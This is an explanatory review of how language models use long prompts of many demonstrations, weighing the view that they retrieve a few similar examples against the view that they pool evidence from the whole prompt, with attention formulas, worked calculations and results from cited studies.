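# Similar examples or all examples: how language models use long prompts of demonstrations

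## How a long prompt of examples is used, and what is in dispute

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. The query follows the demonstrations and is a new input for which the model must produce the output. Early work used a handful of demonstrations because models could read only short prompts. Once models could read tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), researchers began to fill prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. They call this many-shot prompting, where a "shot" is one demonstration.

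Accuracy usually rises as the prompt includes more demonstrations, but researchers disagree about why. The retrieval account is that a longer prompt is more likely to contain a few demonstrations very similar to the query, and the model takes its answer from those. The pooling account is that the model combines evidence from most of the demonstrations.

Most of the evidence comes from classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels. Here is a miniature prompt in the style of Banking-77, a dataset of questions that customers put to a bank:

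```
My payment has been pending since Monday. → pending card payment
The cash machine won't read my card. → card not working
Why hasn't yesterday's card payment gone through? →
```

The first two lines are demonstrations, the last is the query, and the correct continuation is "pending card payment". A model could produce this answer because the query resembles the first line. It could also get some help from both demonstrations, which together show that the task is to name a customer's problem in a few lower-case words.

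The models in question are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and update it through a stack of layers. Tokens take information from earlier tokens through attention. At each position an attention head forms a search vector q and compares it with a key vector k at every earlier position. The better the match, the larger the weight:

a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

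where d is the length of the vectors. The head then returns Σ a_i v_i, a weighted average of the value vectors v that those positions hold. Since the weights must sum to one, a head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere. Often that is the very start of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink.

### Encoding and readout

A token can attend only to what precedes it, so the model uses the demonstrations in two stages. In encoding, the model computes internal representations of the demonstrations, and later demonstrations may draw on earlier ones. In readout, the query attends to those representations and the model forms an answer.

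Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced both stages in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using two-label prompts with at most twelve demonstrations. During encoding, about twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the label token that follows it. During readout, about ninety heads in the upper layers match the query's class against those stored classes and copy out the labels. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, found a similar order in Gemma-2 2B with three and ten demonstrations, where the lower layers build a representation of each example and the higher layers combine them. Neither study provides much direct evidence about prompts with a thousand demonstrations.

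At that scale, the best evidence that the stages can be separated comes from engineering. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) encode a pool of up to about 3,000 demonstrations once, store the keys and values, and reuse them for every later query. This works because the query comes last, so the encoding of the demonstrations cannot depend on it.

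Readout is therefore the only stage at which a model can favour demonstrations because they resemble the query, whereas pooling could happen during encoding or readout. Some experiments affect only one of these stages. For example, blocking attention between demonstrations changes how they are encoded, but the query can still attend to all of them.

### The accuracy curve

Five classification datasets recur in this literature. TREC consists of questions labelled by the kind of answer they ask for, and TREC-fine has narrower labels for the same questions. NLU consists of conversational requests. Banking-77 contains customers' questions to a bank, and researchers have criticised some of its labels as inaccurate. Clinic-150 has 150 labels for requests from ten domains, plus one for requests that fit none of the others.

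The central measurement comes from Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They used a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to read 80,000 tokens. Demonstrations in their five datasets average 21 to 27 tokens, so a thousand fit easily, while the original Llama-2 has room for only 100 to 162. They drew demonstrations at random, averaged results over ten shuffles, tested on 250 inputs per dataset, and allowed the model to output only valid labels. Going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the datasets, and by as much as 50.8 points on one. The model's best accuracy ranged from 77.2% on TREC-fine to 90.0% on TREC.

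The gains do level off. Bertsch and colleagues define the saturation point as the smallest number of demonstrations tested at which a model reaches 95% of its own best accuracy on a dataset:

| Dataset | Labels | Llama-2-7B, 32k window | Llama-2-7B, 80k window | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| NLU | 68 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 500 | 750 | 500 |
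| Clinic-150 | 151 | 750 | 1,000 | 750 |

The saturation points in the 80k column work out to between 7 and 13 demonstrations per label, a much narrower range than the raw counts. But the number of labels does not fully explain when the model saturates. When Bertsch and colleagues discarded half the labels at random, the 80k model saturated earlier on Banking-77 and Clinic-150 but slightly later, as a share of its window, on TREC-fine and NLU.

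The saturation point also depends on the model's context window. The original Llama-2 saturates on TREC at 20 demonstrations, with a best accuracy of 82.3%, while the 32k version reaches 93.1%. A model can also pass the 95% threshold while its accuracy is still rising slowly. This may partly explain why *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (Upasani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much later plateau. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Banking-77, accuracy rose until there were 50 to 70 demonstrations per label, or 3,850 to 5,390 in all.

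The effect of adding demonstrations also depended on the number of labels in *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion. Performance on two-label tasks levelled off at 16 to 32 demonstrations, while many-label tasks showed no clear plateau at 128. The pattern is less consistent across models. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations from Clinic-150, in a single run that did not restrict outputs to valid labels, and accuracy flattened early. The number of invalid labels kept falling after that, so extra demonstrations help partly by showing the model which answers are permitted.

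*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for long prompts, replaced the label names in the same five datasets with numbers so that models could not rely on what the names mean. As prompts grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, average accuracy rose from 71.3% to 83.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, stayed between 82.6% and 87.2% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and fell from 74.2% to 28.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yen and colleagues suspect that heavy instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) harms in-context learning in some closed models. Gains can also be small on tables of data. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that from 8 to 512 demonstrations, GPT-5-mini improved by only about 4.7% and o3-mini by about 1.8%. The two accounts therefore compete to explain a steep curve that appears in certain models on text classification with many labels.

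Retrieval and pooling can both explain why performance rises steeply and then levels off as demonstrations are added. Suppose the 77 labels of Banking-77 were equally common. With ten random demonstrations, about 88 queries in 100 would have no demonstration of the right label. With 750, a typical query would have about ten. Retrieval predicts a steep rise because the best match among ten is likely to be close to the query, and pooling predicts one because ten examples describe a label better than one or none. Both are also consistent with the leveling off, since a new demonstration eventually adds neither a closer match nor much new evidence.

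### The answer as a weighted vote

One formula covers both accounts. Give each demonstration i a weight w_i, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. The score of a label y is then

score(y) = Σ w_i, summed over the demonstrations labelled y

and the prediction is the label with the highest score. Classifiers of this form are older than many-shot prompting. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016) set the weights by how similar a new input was to each labelled example, passing the similarities through the same exponential-and-normalise step that attention uses. Attention itself is a case of a statistical method from 1964, Nadaraya-Watson estimation, which averages known outcomes with more weight on the nearer ones, as *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) points out.

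Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, proved that, under assumptions about how training text arises, ideal Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches a similarity-weighted vote as demonstrations accumulate. To test whether a real language model behaves this way, they ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on SST-2, a sentiment dataset with two labels, and averaged the demonstrations' labels using the attention weights of single heads. In the best heads, the result matched the model's own answer up to 89.2% of the time. Much of this agreement could arise simply because both were usually right. The model was correct on 89.6% of inputs and the reconstructed vote on as many as 86.4%, and two classifiers with those accuracies but unrelated errors would agree about 79% of the time. The observed match is higher, though it comes from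 the best heads picked out of many.

The formula also ignores the order of the demonstrations, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, although shuffling them changes some of a model's answers. Order matters less in long prompts. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 demonstrations as with 10. The weight w_i represents a demonstration's total influence on the answer, summed over many heads and layers, rather than the attention of any one head, and experimenters have to estimate it.

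With the weights in hand, the question of "a few examples or most of them" becomes a quantity, the effective number of examples:

N_eff = 1 / Σ w_i²

If n demonstrations have equal weight, N_eff is n. If one demonstration has all the weight, N_eff is 1. A nearest-neighbour classifier that gives equal votes to the k most similar examples has an N_eff of exactly k. (Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament, so that tiny parties hardly register.)

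If one demonstration in a prompt of 1,000 has weight 0.5 and the other 999 share the remaining 0.5 equally, the squared weights sum to 0.25 + 999 × (0.5/999)², or about 0.25025, so N_eff is just under 4. By that measure the model uses about four examples, even though the other 999 together carry half the total weight.

The effect of that half of the weight depends on the labels. If the 999 demonstrations are split evenly over 77 labels, they add only about 0.0065 to each label, and the one heavy demonstration determines the answer. With two labels, the 999 can at most produce a tie, and only if they all have the other label. If the heavy demonstration's weight is lowered to 0.4, N_eff rises only to about 6.2, but the other label now wins whenever more than five-sixths of the 999 have it. Retrieval and pooling are therefore two ends of a scale, and a model can be near the retrieval end by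 this measure while the rest of the prompt still determines the answer to some queries.

N_eff measures how concentrated the weight is, not where it falls. A model could put most of its weight on the latest demonstration, whatever its content. This is plausible because when Gao and Gao disabled the heads that work against the most recently seen label, the model became biased towards that label. A low N_eff is therefore evidence for retrieval only if the heavily weighted demonstrations are also the similar ones. A high N_eff can be just as ambiguous. Gao and Gao found that each reading head gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to the demonstrations whose class matches the query's, so each one gets less as more are added. In such a head, N_eff would grow with the prompt even though the head reads mainly from one class.

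### What "pooling" can mean

Much of the disagreement turns on the word "pooling", which covers at least three different claims.

Pooling at readout is the claim that many demonstrations contribute votes, meaning that N_eff is large. The demonstrations don't have to interact for this to happen, because a model could encode each one separately and still average over several hundred of them when the query arrives.

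Pooling during encoding is the claim that the model combines information across demonstrations before it reads the query, so that the ninetieth example has a better representation than it would have had alone. Bakalova and colleagues saw this in Gemma-2 2B on some tasks but not others. When they cut the paths between demonstrations, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks but less than 60% on the other two, capitalising words and naming a country's capital.

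The most ambitious claim is that the model estimates a rule and applies it to inputs unlike any demonstration. The capitals task shows that in-context learning cannot be only a vote among the demonstrations' labels. If the prompt pairs Peru with Lima and Kenya with Nairobi, the answer for Japan is Tokyo, which no weighting of the labels in the prompt can produce. Bakalova and colleagues also replaced the information that the final position receives from the demonstrations with the equivalent from other country–capital pairs, and performance held up, so the information passed to the query identified the task rather than the particular cities. However, Gemma-2 had already learned the capitals in training, and the demonstrations only had to indicate which existing skill to use. Success with capitals is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the harder task of working out unfamiliar boundaries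 between 77 kinds of banking question from a prompt.

Papers define the dispute differently. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) sorts tasks into "similar-sample learning", where a model mainly needs to find relevant examples, and "all-sample learning", where it needs to understand the prompt as a whole. On this view, the answer can differ by task. Bertsch and colleagues address the mechanism, hypothesizing that attention selects relevant examples and that the model does not build up a complex decision boundary by encoding examples together. They contrast retrieval with pooling during encoding and with learning a rule, but they do not specify how many examples attention selects. A model that encoded its demonstrations separately and then averaged 300 of them would fit their account of encoding while still pooling at readout.

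## The view that models retrieve the most similar examples

Bertsch and colleagues call their hypothesis "retrieval in-context". A longer prompt gives the model more demonstrations to attend to when it processes the query, and more earlier demonstrations to draw on when it encodes each demonstration. They argue that most of the benefit comes from the first change. On this view, a model does better with 1,000 demonstrations than with 50 because its prompt is more likely to contain a question that closely resembles the new one, not because it has learned more about the 77 kinds of banking question.

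Part of their case comes from using BM25, a standard score of word overlap, to pick the training examples most like each query. With one demonstration on Banking-77, this gave accuracy 51.5 points higher than random selection. With 1,500 demonstrations, the advantage was only 4.9 points. The retrieval account explains the drop, since a random prompt of 1,500 already contains close matches for most queries and attention can find them without BM25. Choosing similar demonstrations also makes up for a short prompt. The original Llama-2 reached 93.2% on Banking-77 with BM25, while the version that reads 80,000 tokens reached 88.1% at best with random demonstrations.

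These comparisons are less decisive than they look. BM25 could choose from about 10,000 training examples, several times as many as fit in the longest prompt. And a prompt of the hundred best matches will usually contain many examples with the right label, so a model that averaged over all of them would do well too. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that in long prompts only a small number of demonstrations chosen for similarity effectively improve performance, and recommends adding a few of them to a much larger random set. This finding is consistent with retrieval, but it doesn't show how much the random set contributes.

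### Attention heads that could do the retrieving

The account needs machinery, and its supporters can point to two kinds of attention head that researchers have found in language models.

An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token and copies the token that followed it. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat" and, much later, "the cat". In an early layer, another head records in each token's vector which token came before it, so the vector for "sat" includes "preceded by cat". At the second "cat", the induction head finds the position with that record and raises the probability of "sat" as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that, even in large models, such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal repetition.

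Customers rarely repeat each other word for word, so classification needs a looser match. The head has to match the question "Why hasn't yesterday's card payment gone through?" to the example "My payment has been pending since Monday", then copy that example's label. The heads that Gao and Gao found work somewhat like this, but they match sentences by class, so they are better evidence for a different account.

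In experiments that switch heads off, induction heads play a smaller role than the 2022 paper proposed. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task to the query. The function-vector heads mattered more for accuracy on prompts with a few demonstrations. The findings differ partly because earlier work often measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A head can improve that measure without helping the model learn a labelling task. Induction heads also rely on other heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), switching off a separate group of "context matching" heads reduced both the model's accuracy on artificial sequences and the induction heads' ability to learn.

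Retrieval heads copy a relevant passage from anywhere in a long prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified them by hiding a sentence (the "needle") in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only this sentence answers. A head scores a hit when the model is producing a word of the needle and the head's strongest attention falls on that same word in the text. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

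retrieval score = (needle tokens the head copied) / (all needle tokens)

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 such tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Masking the top 50, roughly 5% of all heads, brought every tested model's needle score below 50, while masking random heads lowered the score much less. The models included a Llama-2-7B extended to 80,000 tokens, like the one Bertsch and colleagues used.

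There is also evidence that a few heads can control which part of a prompt a model uses. In *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct twenty documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. The model answered 59% of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 91.6% when they increased the attention that 20 of the model's 672 heads gave to the right document, and fell to 32% when they reduced it, close to the 27.6% the model scored without the document. But even the most focused of these heads spread its attention widely, giving the right document only 21% on average and the other nineteen documents 52% together.

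No study up to late 2026 appears to have masked retrieval heads and then measured accuracy on prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. Recent work has kept to other tasks: *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), for instance, switches heads off on needle tests and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages. The nearest test on many-shot prompts is indirect. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, made a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its retrieval heads masked, then trained the original model to prefer its own responses to the copy's. This raised the heads' retrieval scores. On HELMET at 128,000 tokens, the results were:

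| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with citations | 3.09 | 5.25 |
| Re-ranking passages | 13.73 | 18.16 |
| Many-shot classification | 83.80 | 84.92 |

Training against a copy of the model with other, randomly chosen heads masked brought the many-shot score to 84.28, so at most about half the small gain seems specific to retrieval heads. Many-shot classification may depend little on these heads, or they may already have been good enough for it.

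*Cache Me If You Can* (2025), a study of how to reduce the memory that long prompts need, points towards the first explanation. One version of a model, with 70% of its heads restricted to local attention, scored only 21.6 on a test of exact recall but 71.2 on many-shot in-context learning. For comparison, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1 on recall and 83.8 on many-shot classification in Ma and Okazaki's tests, though the conditions may differ. The model seems to keep much of its ability to use many-shot prompts even when it loses most of its ability to retrieve text word for word.

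That is awkward for a version of the account that relies on retrieval heads as Wu and colleagues defined them, but less so for the account in general, because their score only counts exact copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that find passages by meaning, which is what a banking query calls for. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), which examines heads that represent the task itself, reports a result that is harder to accommodate. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the number of these heads or the strength of their output as demonstrations were added. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that extra demonstrations do something besides supplying closer matches.

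### From a weighted vote to a nearest neighbour

Attention doesn't need a specialised copying circuit to behave like retrieval. Let s_i be the similarity between the query and demonstration i, and let α set how strongly a head responds to differences in similarity. The softmax then gives demonstration i the weight

w_i = exp(α s_i) / Σ_j exp(α s_j)

and if the head reads out labels, its output is a similarity-weighted vote. The ratio between the weights of two demonstrations is exp(α × the difference in their similarities). As α grows, the closest demonstration's share approaches one, and the vote turns into a one-nearest-neighbour rule.

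Take a prompt of 1,000 demonstrations in which the closest has a similarity of 0.9 and all the others 0.5. The last column uses the effective number of examples, N_eff:

| α | Weight on the closest demonstration | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 279 |
| 20 | 75% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 99% | 1.0 |

So α largely determines whether a head pools or retrieves, but prompt length also matters. With α at 10 and ten demonstrations, the closest would have 86% of the weight. A head that retrieves in a short prompt can pool in a long one, because the weights of many weak matches add up. To keep retrieving, it needs sharper scores or closer matches, and longer prompts tend to contain closer matches.

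Which examples count as similar depends on the model. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023), a retitled version of the paper by Han and colleagues, compares attention weights with a measure of whether the model predicts similar outputs for two texts when given each alone. The correlations were not high, but the heads most involved in in-context learning mostly attended to demonstrations that were similar by this measure. Two questions with few words in common could therefore be close neighbours that BM25 would miss.

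Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that attention can learn the nearest-neighbour rule through training. They studied a single softmax attention layer whose inputs are points on a sphere, each labelled +1 or −1, and trained it to output the label of the point nearest to the query. Gradient descent, the standard training method, brings the error to zero from a suitable starting point. The trained layer also stays close to the rule on new kinds of data, as long as the nearest point is usually clearly nearer to the query than any point with the opposite label. However, the training target is the nearest label by definition, and labels in the training data can be independent of position, so the other points provide no useful information. The proof therefore shows that attention can learn to retrieve when it is trained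 to do so, but does not establish whether training on ordinary text has the same effect.

Voting among several neighbours is harder. Wu and Cao (2026) proved in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* that a single pass through one attention layer can't do it reliably for three, five or any larger odd number K of neighbours, provided there are at least K + 2 points. Whatever the layer's settings, it gives the wrong answer for some arrangement of well-separated points. Suppose the nearest point is labelled +1 and the next two −1. A three-neighbour vote gives −1, but a very sharp head would follow the nearest point, and a flatter one would also count points further away.

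Wu and Cao's solution is to let the transformer write intermediate steps before answering:

1. The layer attends to the nearest point, adds its label to a running total, and records which point it has used.
2. That record lowers the used point's score by about 2α. Similarities on the sphere run from −1 to 1, so this is enough to put the point behind every unused one.
3. The layer now attends to the next nearest point, and repeats the process until it has counted K labels. The sign of the total is the answer.

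They prove that gradient descent finds this procedure even when training shows the layer only the first step, but under restrictive assumptions. The proof covers two labels and no text. The training result also assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, that some of the layer's weights are fixed in advance at suitable values, and that gradient descent uses the exact average error over all possible data instead of a finite sample. A language model answering a many-shot classification prompt usually produces the label without intermediate steps. Its dozens of layers could perhaps select neighbours one after another, but neither the positive nor the negative result applies to that case.

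### How training affects copying

If models learn to retrieve, their training data should affect how well they do it. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrast Matters* by fine-tuning four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on prompts containing up to five demonstrations. The tasks were translation, writing database queries, and turning sentences into formal commands. The researchers varied how closely the demonstrations resembled the input that the model had to answer.

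Models trained with random demonstrations largely stopped using demonstrations. Their accuracy hardly improved when the prompt contained a close match, and in those cases they did worse than models fine-tuned without demonstrations. Models trained only with similar demonstrations made good use of close matches, but in most settings they did worse without one. They were also more likely to copy blindly. To measure this, Malu and colleagues put a paraphrase of the input in the prompt and shuffled the outputs, so that the paraphrase had another example's output. A model that copies by similarity should reproduce the output attached to the paraphrase. The models trained on similar demonstrations more often produced something resembling one of the other outputs.

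Training worked best on a mixture of prompts, some with random demonstrations, some with similar ones, and some with one similar demonstration among random ones. Models trained this way used close matches when they had them and did about as well as the alternatives when they didn't. This makes sense because a model has to see both relevant and irrelevant examples to learn to tell them apart.

This result only partly supports the retrieval account, because it shows that ordinary language models can learn to copy according to similarity but can equally well learn not to. Two models of the same size might therefore use the same long prompt in different ways. Malu and colleagues did not study classification, and they leave open what happens with many demonstrations, where even a random selection will contain some close matches and many distant ones.

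### How much coverage could explain

The simplest argument for the retrieval account needs no claims about attention heads. If 77 labels are equally common, the expected share of them that appears in n random demonstrations is

1 − (76/77)^n

The chance that a prompt contains at least one demonstration with the right label is about 63% with 77 demonstrations and about 95% with 231. A model that answered correctly when, and only when, the prompt contained such a demonstration would improve from 12% accuracy with ten demonstrations to 95% with 231, even though it never combined evidence from two examples.

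But label coverage is nearly complete well before real models stop improving. The 80,000-token Llama-2 needed 750 demonstrations to come within 5% of its best accuracy on Banking-77. To account for the later gains, retrieval has to assume that one example per label is not enough, and that the closest match keeps getting closer. That is reasonable, since customers can describe a pending payment in several ways. Suppose each label covers five equally common kinds of question, making 385 in all:

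| Demonstrations | Labels in the prompt | Kinds of question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 3% |
| 77 | 63% | 18% |
| 231 | 95% | 45% |
| 750 | over 99% | 86% |
| 1,500 | over 99% | 98% |

The last column keeps rising for about as long as the accuracy of real models does. But the number five is invented, and a different number would move the curve. The calculation shows that accuracy can rise steeply and for a long time without any pooling, though it can't rule pooling out.

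### What the account predicts

To separate retrieval from pooling, researchers have to change the prompt, or the model's access to it, in ways that affect the two differently. If the answer comes from a few close matches, then:

- Keeping only the demonstrations most similar to the query should preserve most of the accuracy of the full prompt. Removing them should do far more harm than removing the same number at random.
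- A nearest-neighbour classifier should be about as accurate as the language model and make many of the same mistakes, as long as it measures similarity in roughly the way the model does.
- Blocking most of the attention between demonstrations should make little difference if the query can still attend to all of them. Bertsch and colleagues derive this prediction explicitly.
- Sorting the demonstrations by label should also matter little, because the same close matches are still in the prompt.
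- A wrong label should do serious damage on a close match and almost none on a distant one. If a random 20% of the demonstrations have wrong labels, a model that copies a single label will copy a wrong one about 20% of the time, however long the prompt is.
- If the prompt consistently swaps the usual labels or replaces them with invented ones, the model should follow the new labels as soon as it has a close match to copy from.
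- On reasoning problems, extra demonstrations should help less, since two similar problems seldom have the same answer. Any gain from retrieval would have to come from copying a method.

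## The view that models pool evidence from the whole prompt

On the pooling account, a demonstration is evidence about the task, so it can help even if it doesn't resemble the query. For example, someone who has read 750 labelled banking questions has a fair idea of how the bank distinguishes a pending payment from a failed one, and can apply that distinction to a question worded differently from all of them. Supporters of the account differ on whether the model computes a probability for each possible task, fits a rule to the demonstrations, or forms a compact internal description of the task.

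### Weighing up possible tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace in-context learning to ordinary next-word prediction. A biography usually stays a biography from one sentence to the next, so a model predicts text better if it works out early what kind of document it is reading. Given lines stating that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, it can likewise work out that the task is to name a person's nationality. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to do this:

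p(task | demonstrations) ∝ p(task) × p(demonstration 1 | task) × … × p(demonstration n | task)

Here p(task) is the prior, the probability that the model gives the task before it reads any demonstrations. The left-hand side is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The model then averages over tasks to get its answer:

p(answer | query, demonstrations) = Σ p(answer | query, task) × p(task | demonstrations)

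Each demonstration multiplies the odds that a task is the right one, so no single demonstration has to be decisive. Suppose the right task starts with a probability of 1%, and each demonstration is twice as likely under it as under the only alternative. The right task's probability rises to 56% after seven demonstrations, 91% after ten and over 99% after fourteen.

Xie and colleagues proved that the posterior converges on the right task as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration gives enough evidence for that task to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unusual form. For example, a prompt may jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which real biographies don't do. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that a simple random process generates the documents, and that the right task is one of the tasks underlying the training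 text.

If fourteen demonstrations are enough, though, it is hard to see why a model should still be improving at 750. One answer is that each further demonstration adds less than the one before. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the log-odds of a task after N demonstrations as

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

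where b is the prior log-odds, γ the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, the rate of diminishing returns. With b = −4 and γ = 1, a model without diminishing returns (α = 0) reaches even odds after 4 demonstrations and log-odds of +4 after 8. With α = 0.5, the same steps take 16 and 64. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar formula and proposes that more complex hypotheses start with a lower b, which might help explain why tasks with many labels need longer prompts.

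Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations, mostly yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say something in keeping with a given personality. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities on held-out data was 0.98. However, the held-out data differed in how strongly the researchers had also altered the model's internal activations, not in prompt length, so this doesn't show that the formula extrapolates to longer prompts.

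Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve directly from Bayes' rule. In its simplest form, the probability of the correct output after n demonstrations is

(ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

where ρ₁ is the prior of the right task, P₁ is the probability that this task gives to a correct output, ρ₂ and P₂ are the same quantities for the alternatives, and K measures how much the model gets out of each demonstration. They fitted it to seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using prompts that filled the context window. Its average error was 0.163, against 0.160 for an ordinary S-shaped curve and 0.168 for a power law. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning, but that they have not shown it to be Bayesian. The formula also treats all demonstrations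 as identical, so even a perfect fit could not reveal whether those closest to the query count for more.

Other researchers doubt the Bayesian reading altogether. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work on both sides, including an argument that in-context learning is not Bayesian. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that the question is hard to settle partly because the "task" in these formulas is hidden inside the model, and researchers neither know what it is nor control it.

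### Recognising a task and learning one

A model may need only a few demonstrations to choose among familiar tasks, but it could need many more to learn an unfamiliar one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls these task recognition and task learning. Only task learning depends on which label belongs to which input, so a model doing pure task recognition would give the same answer if it saw the inputs and labels but not how they were paired.

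Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families and up to 32 demonstrations. When the labels were random, the models could rely only on recognition. When each label name was consistently replaced with an arbitrary symbol, they had to learn from the demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, recognition put even a 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model about ten points above chance, but it didn't improve much with more demonstrations or larger models. Learning improved with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the real labels.

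If the same holds in longer prompts, the gains from hundreds of demonstrations must come mainly from task learning. That wouldn't show that models pool evidence, because a model that copied the symbol from the closest demonstration would also improve as the prompt grew. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead map the symbols back to concepts they already know. The balance between task recognition and task learning also depends on training. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete while a model trains, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

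Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive both abilities from one Bayesian model. (They call recognition "task retrieval", but they mean retrieving a known skill, not a similar example.) In their model, every task is a linear function, and the tasks seen in training form clusters, such as functions with slopes near +1 and functions with slopes near −1. As demonstrations arrive, the ideal predictor changes the probability of each cluster, which is recognition. It also moves each cluster's centre towards the function that the demonstrations follow, which is learning. For inputs that are single numbers, the new centre is

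w = (w₀ + δ Σ x_i y_i) / (1 + δ Σ x_i²)

where w₀ is the old centre and δ is larger when tasks within a cluster vary more or labels are less noisy. Suppose w₀ is 1, the true slope is 3, δ is 0.1 and every input is +1 or −1. The estimate is 2 after 10 demonstrations, 2.8 after 90 and 2.98 after 990. Lin and Lee show that, under mild assumptions, recognition dominates when demonstrations are few and learning takes over when there are many. This gives the pooling account a better reason for a long accuracy curve than recognition alone.

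They saw the same order in GPT-4, which they gave examples of a biased version of addition. The table shows how often its answers were wrong by the standard of each rule:

| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong as ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
| Wrong as biased addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

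GPT-4 first recognised ordinary addition and then learned the biased rule. Copying answers would rarely work on this task, since a new sum usually has a different answer from the sums in the prompt. But the prompt had sixteen demonstrations of a small change to a familiar skill, so the result may not apply to prompts with a thousand banking questions.

### Fitting a rule inside the network

If w₀ is zero, Lin and Lee's formula for the new centre is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a line while keeping its slope small. This suggests a second form of the account, in which the transformer runs a learning algorithm on the demonstrations as it reads them, without changing its own weights. The best-known candidate is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a rule in the direction that reduces its errors. Starting from a slope of zero, one step on the squared error gives this prediction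 for a query x:

ŷ = η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

where η is the step size. An attention head without the softmax can compute this if its keys are the inputs x_i and its values the outputs y_i.

The formula also looks like retrieval, since it weights each output by how well the input matches the query. But the two give different answers when the query lies outside the range of the demonstrations. If the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and the query is 10, a nearest-neighbour rule answers 4, and no weighted average of the outputs can exceed 4. One gradient step with η = 0.2 gives 20.

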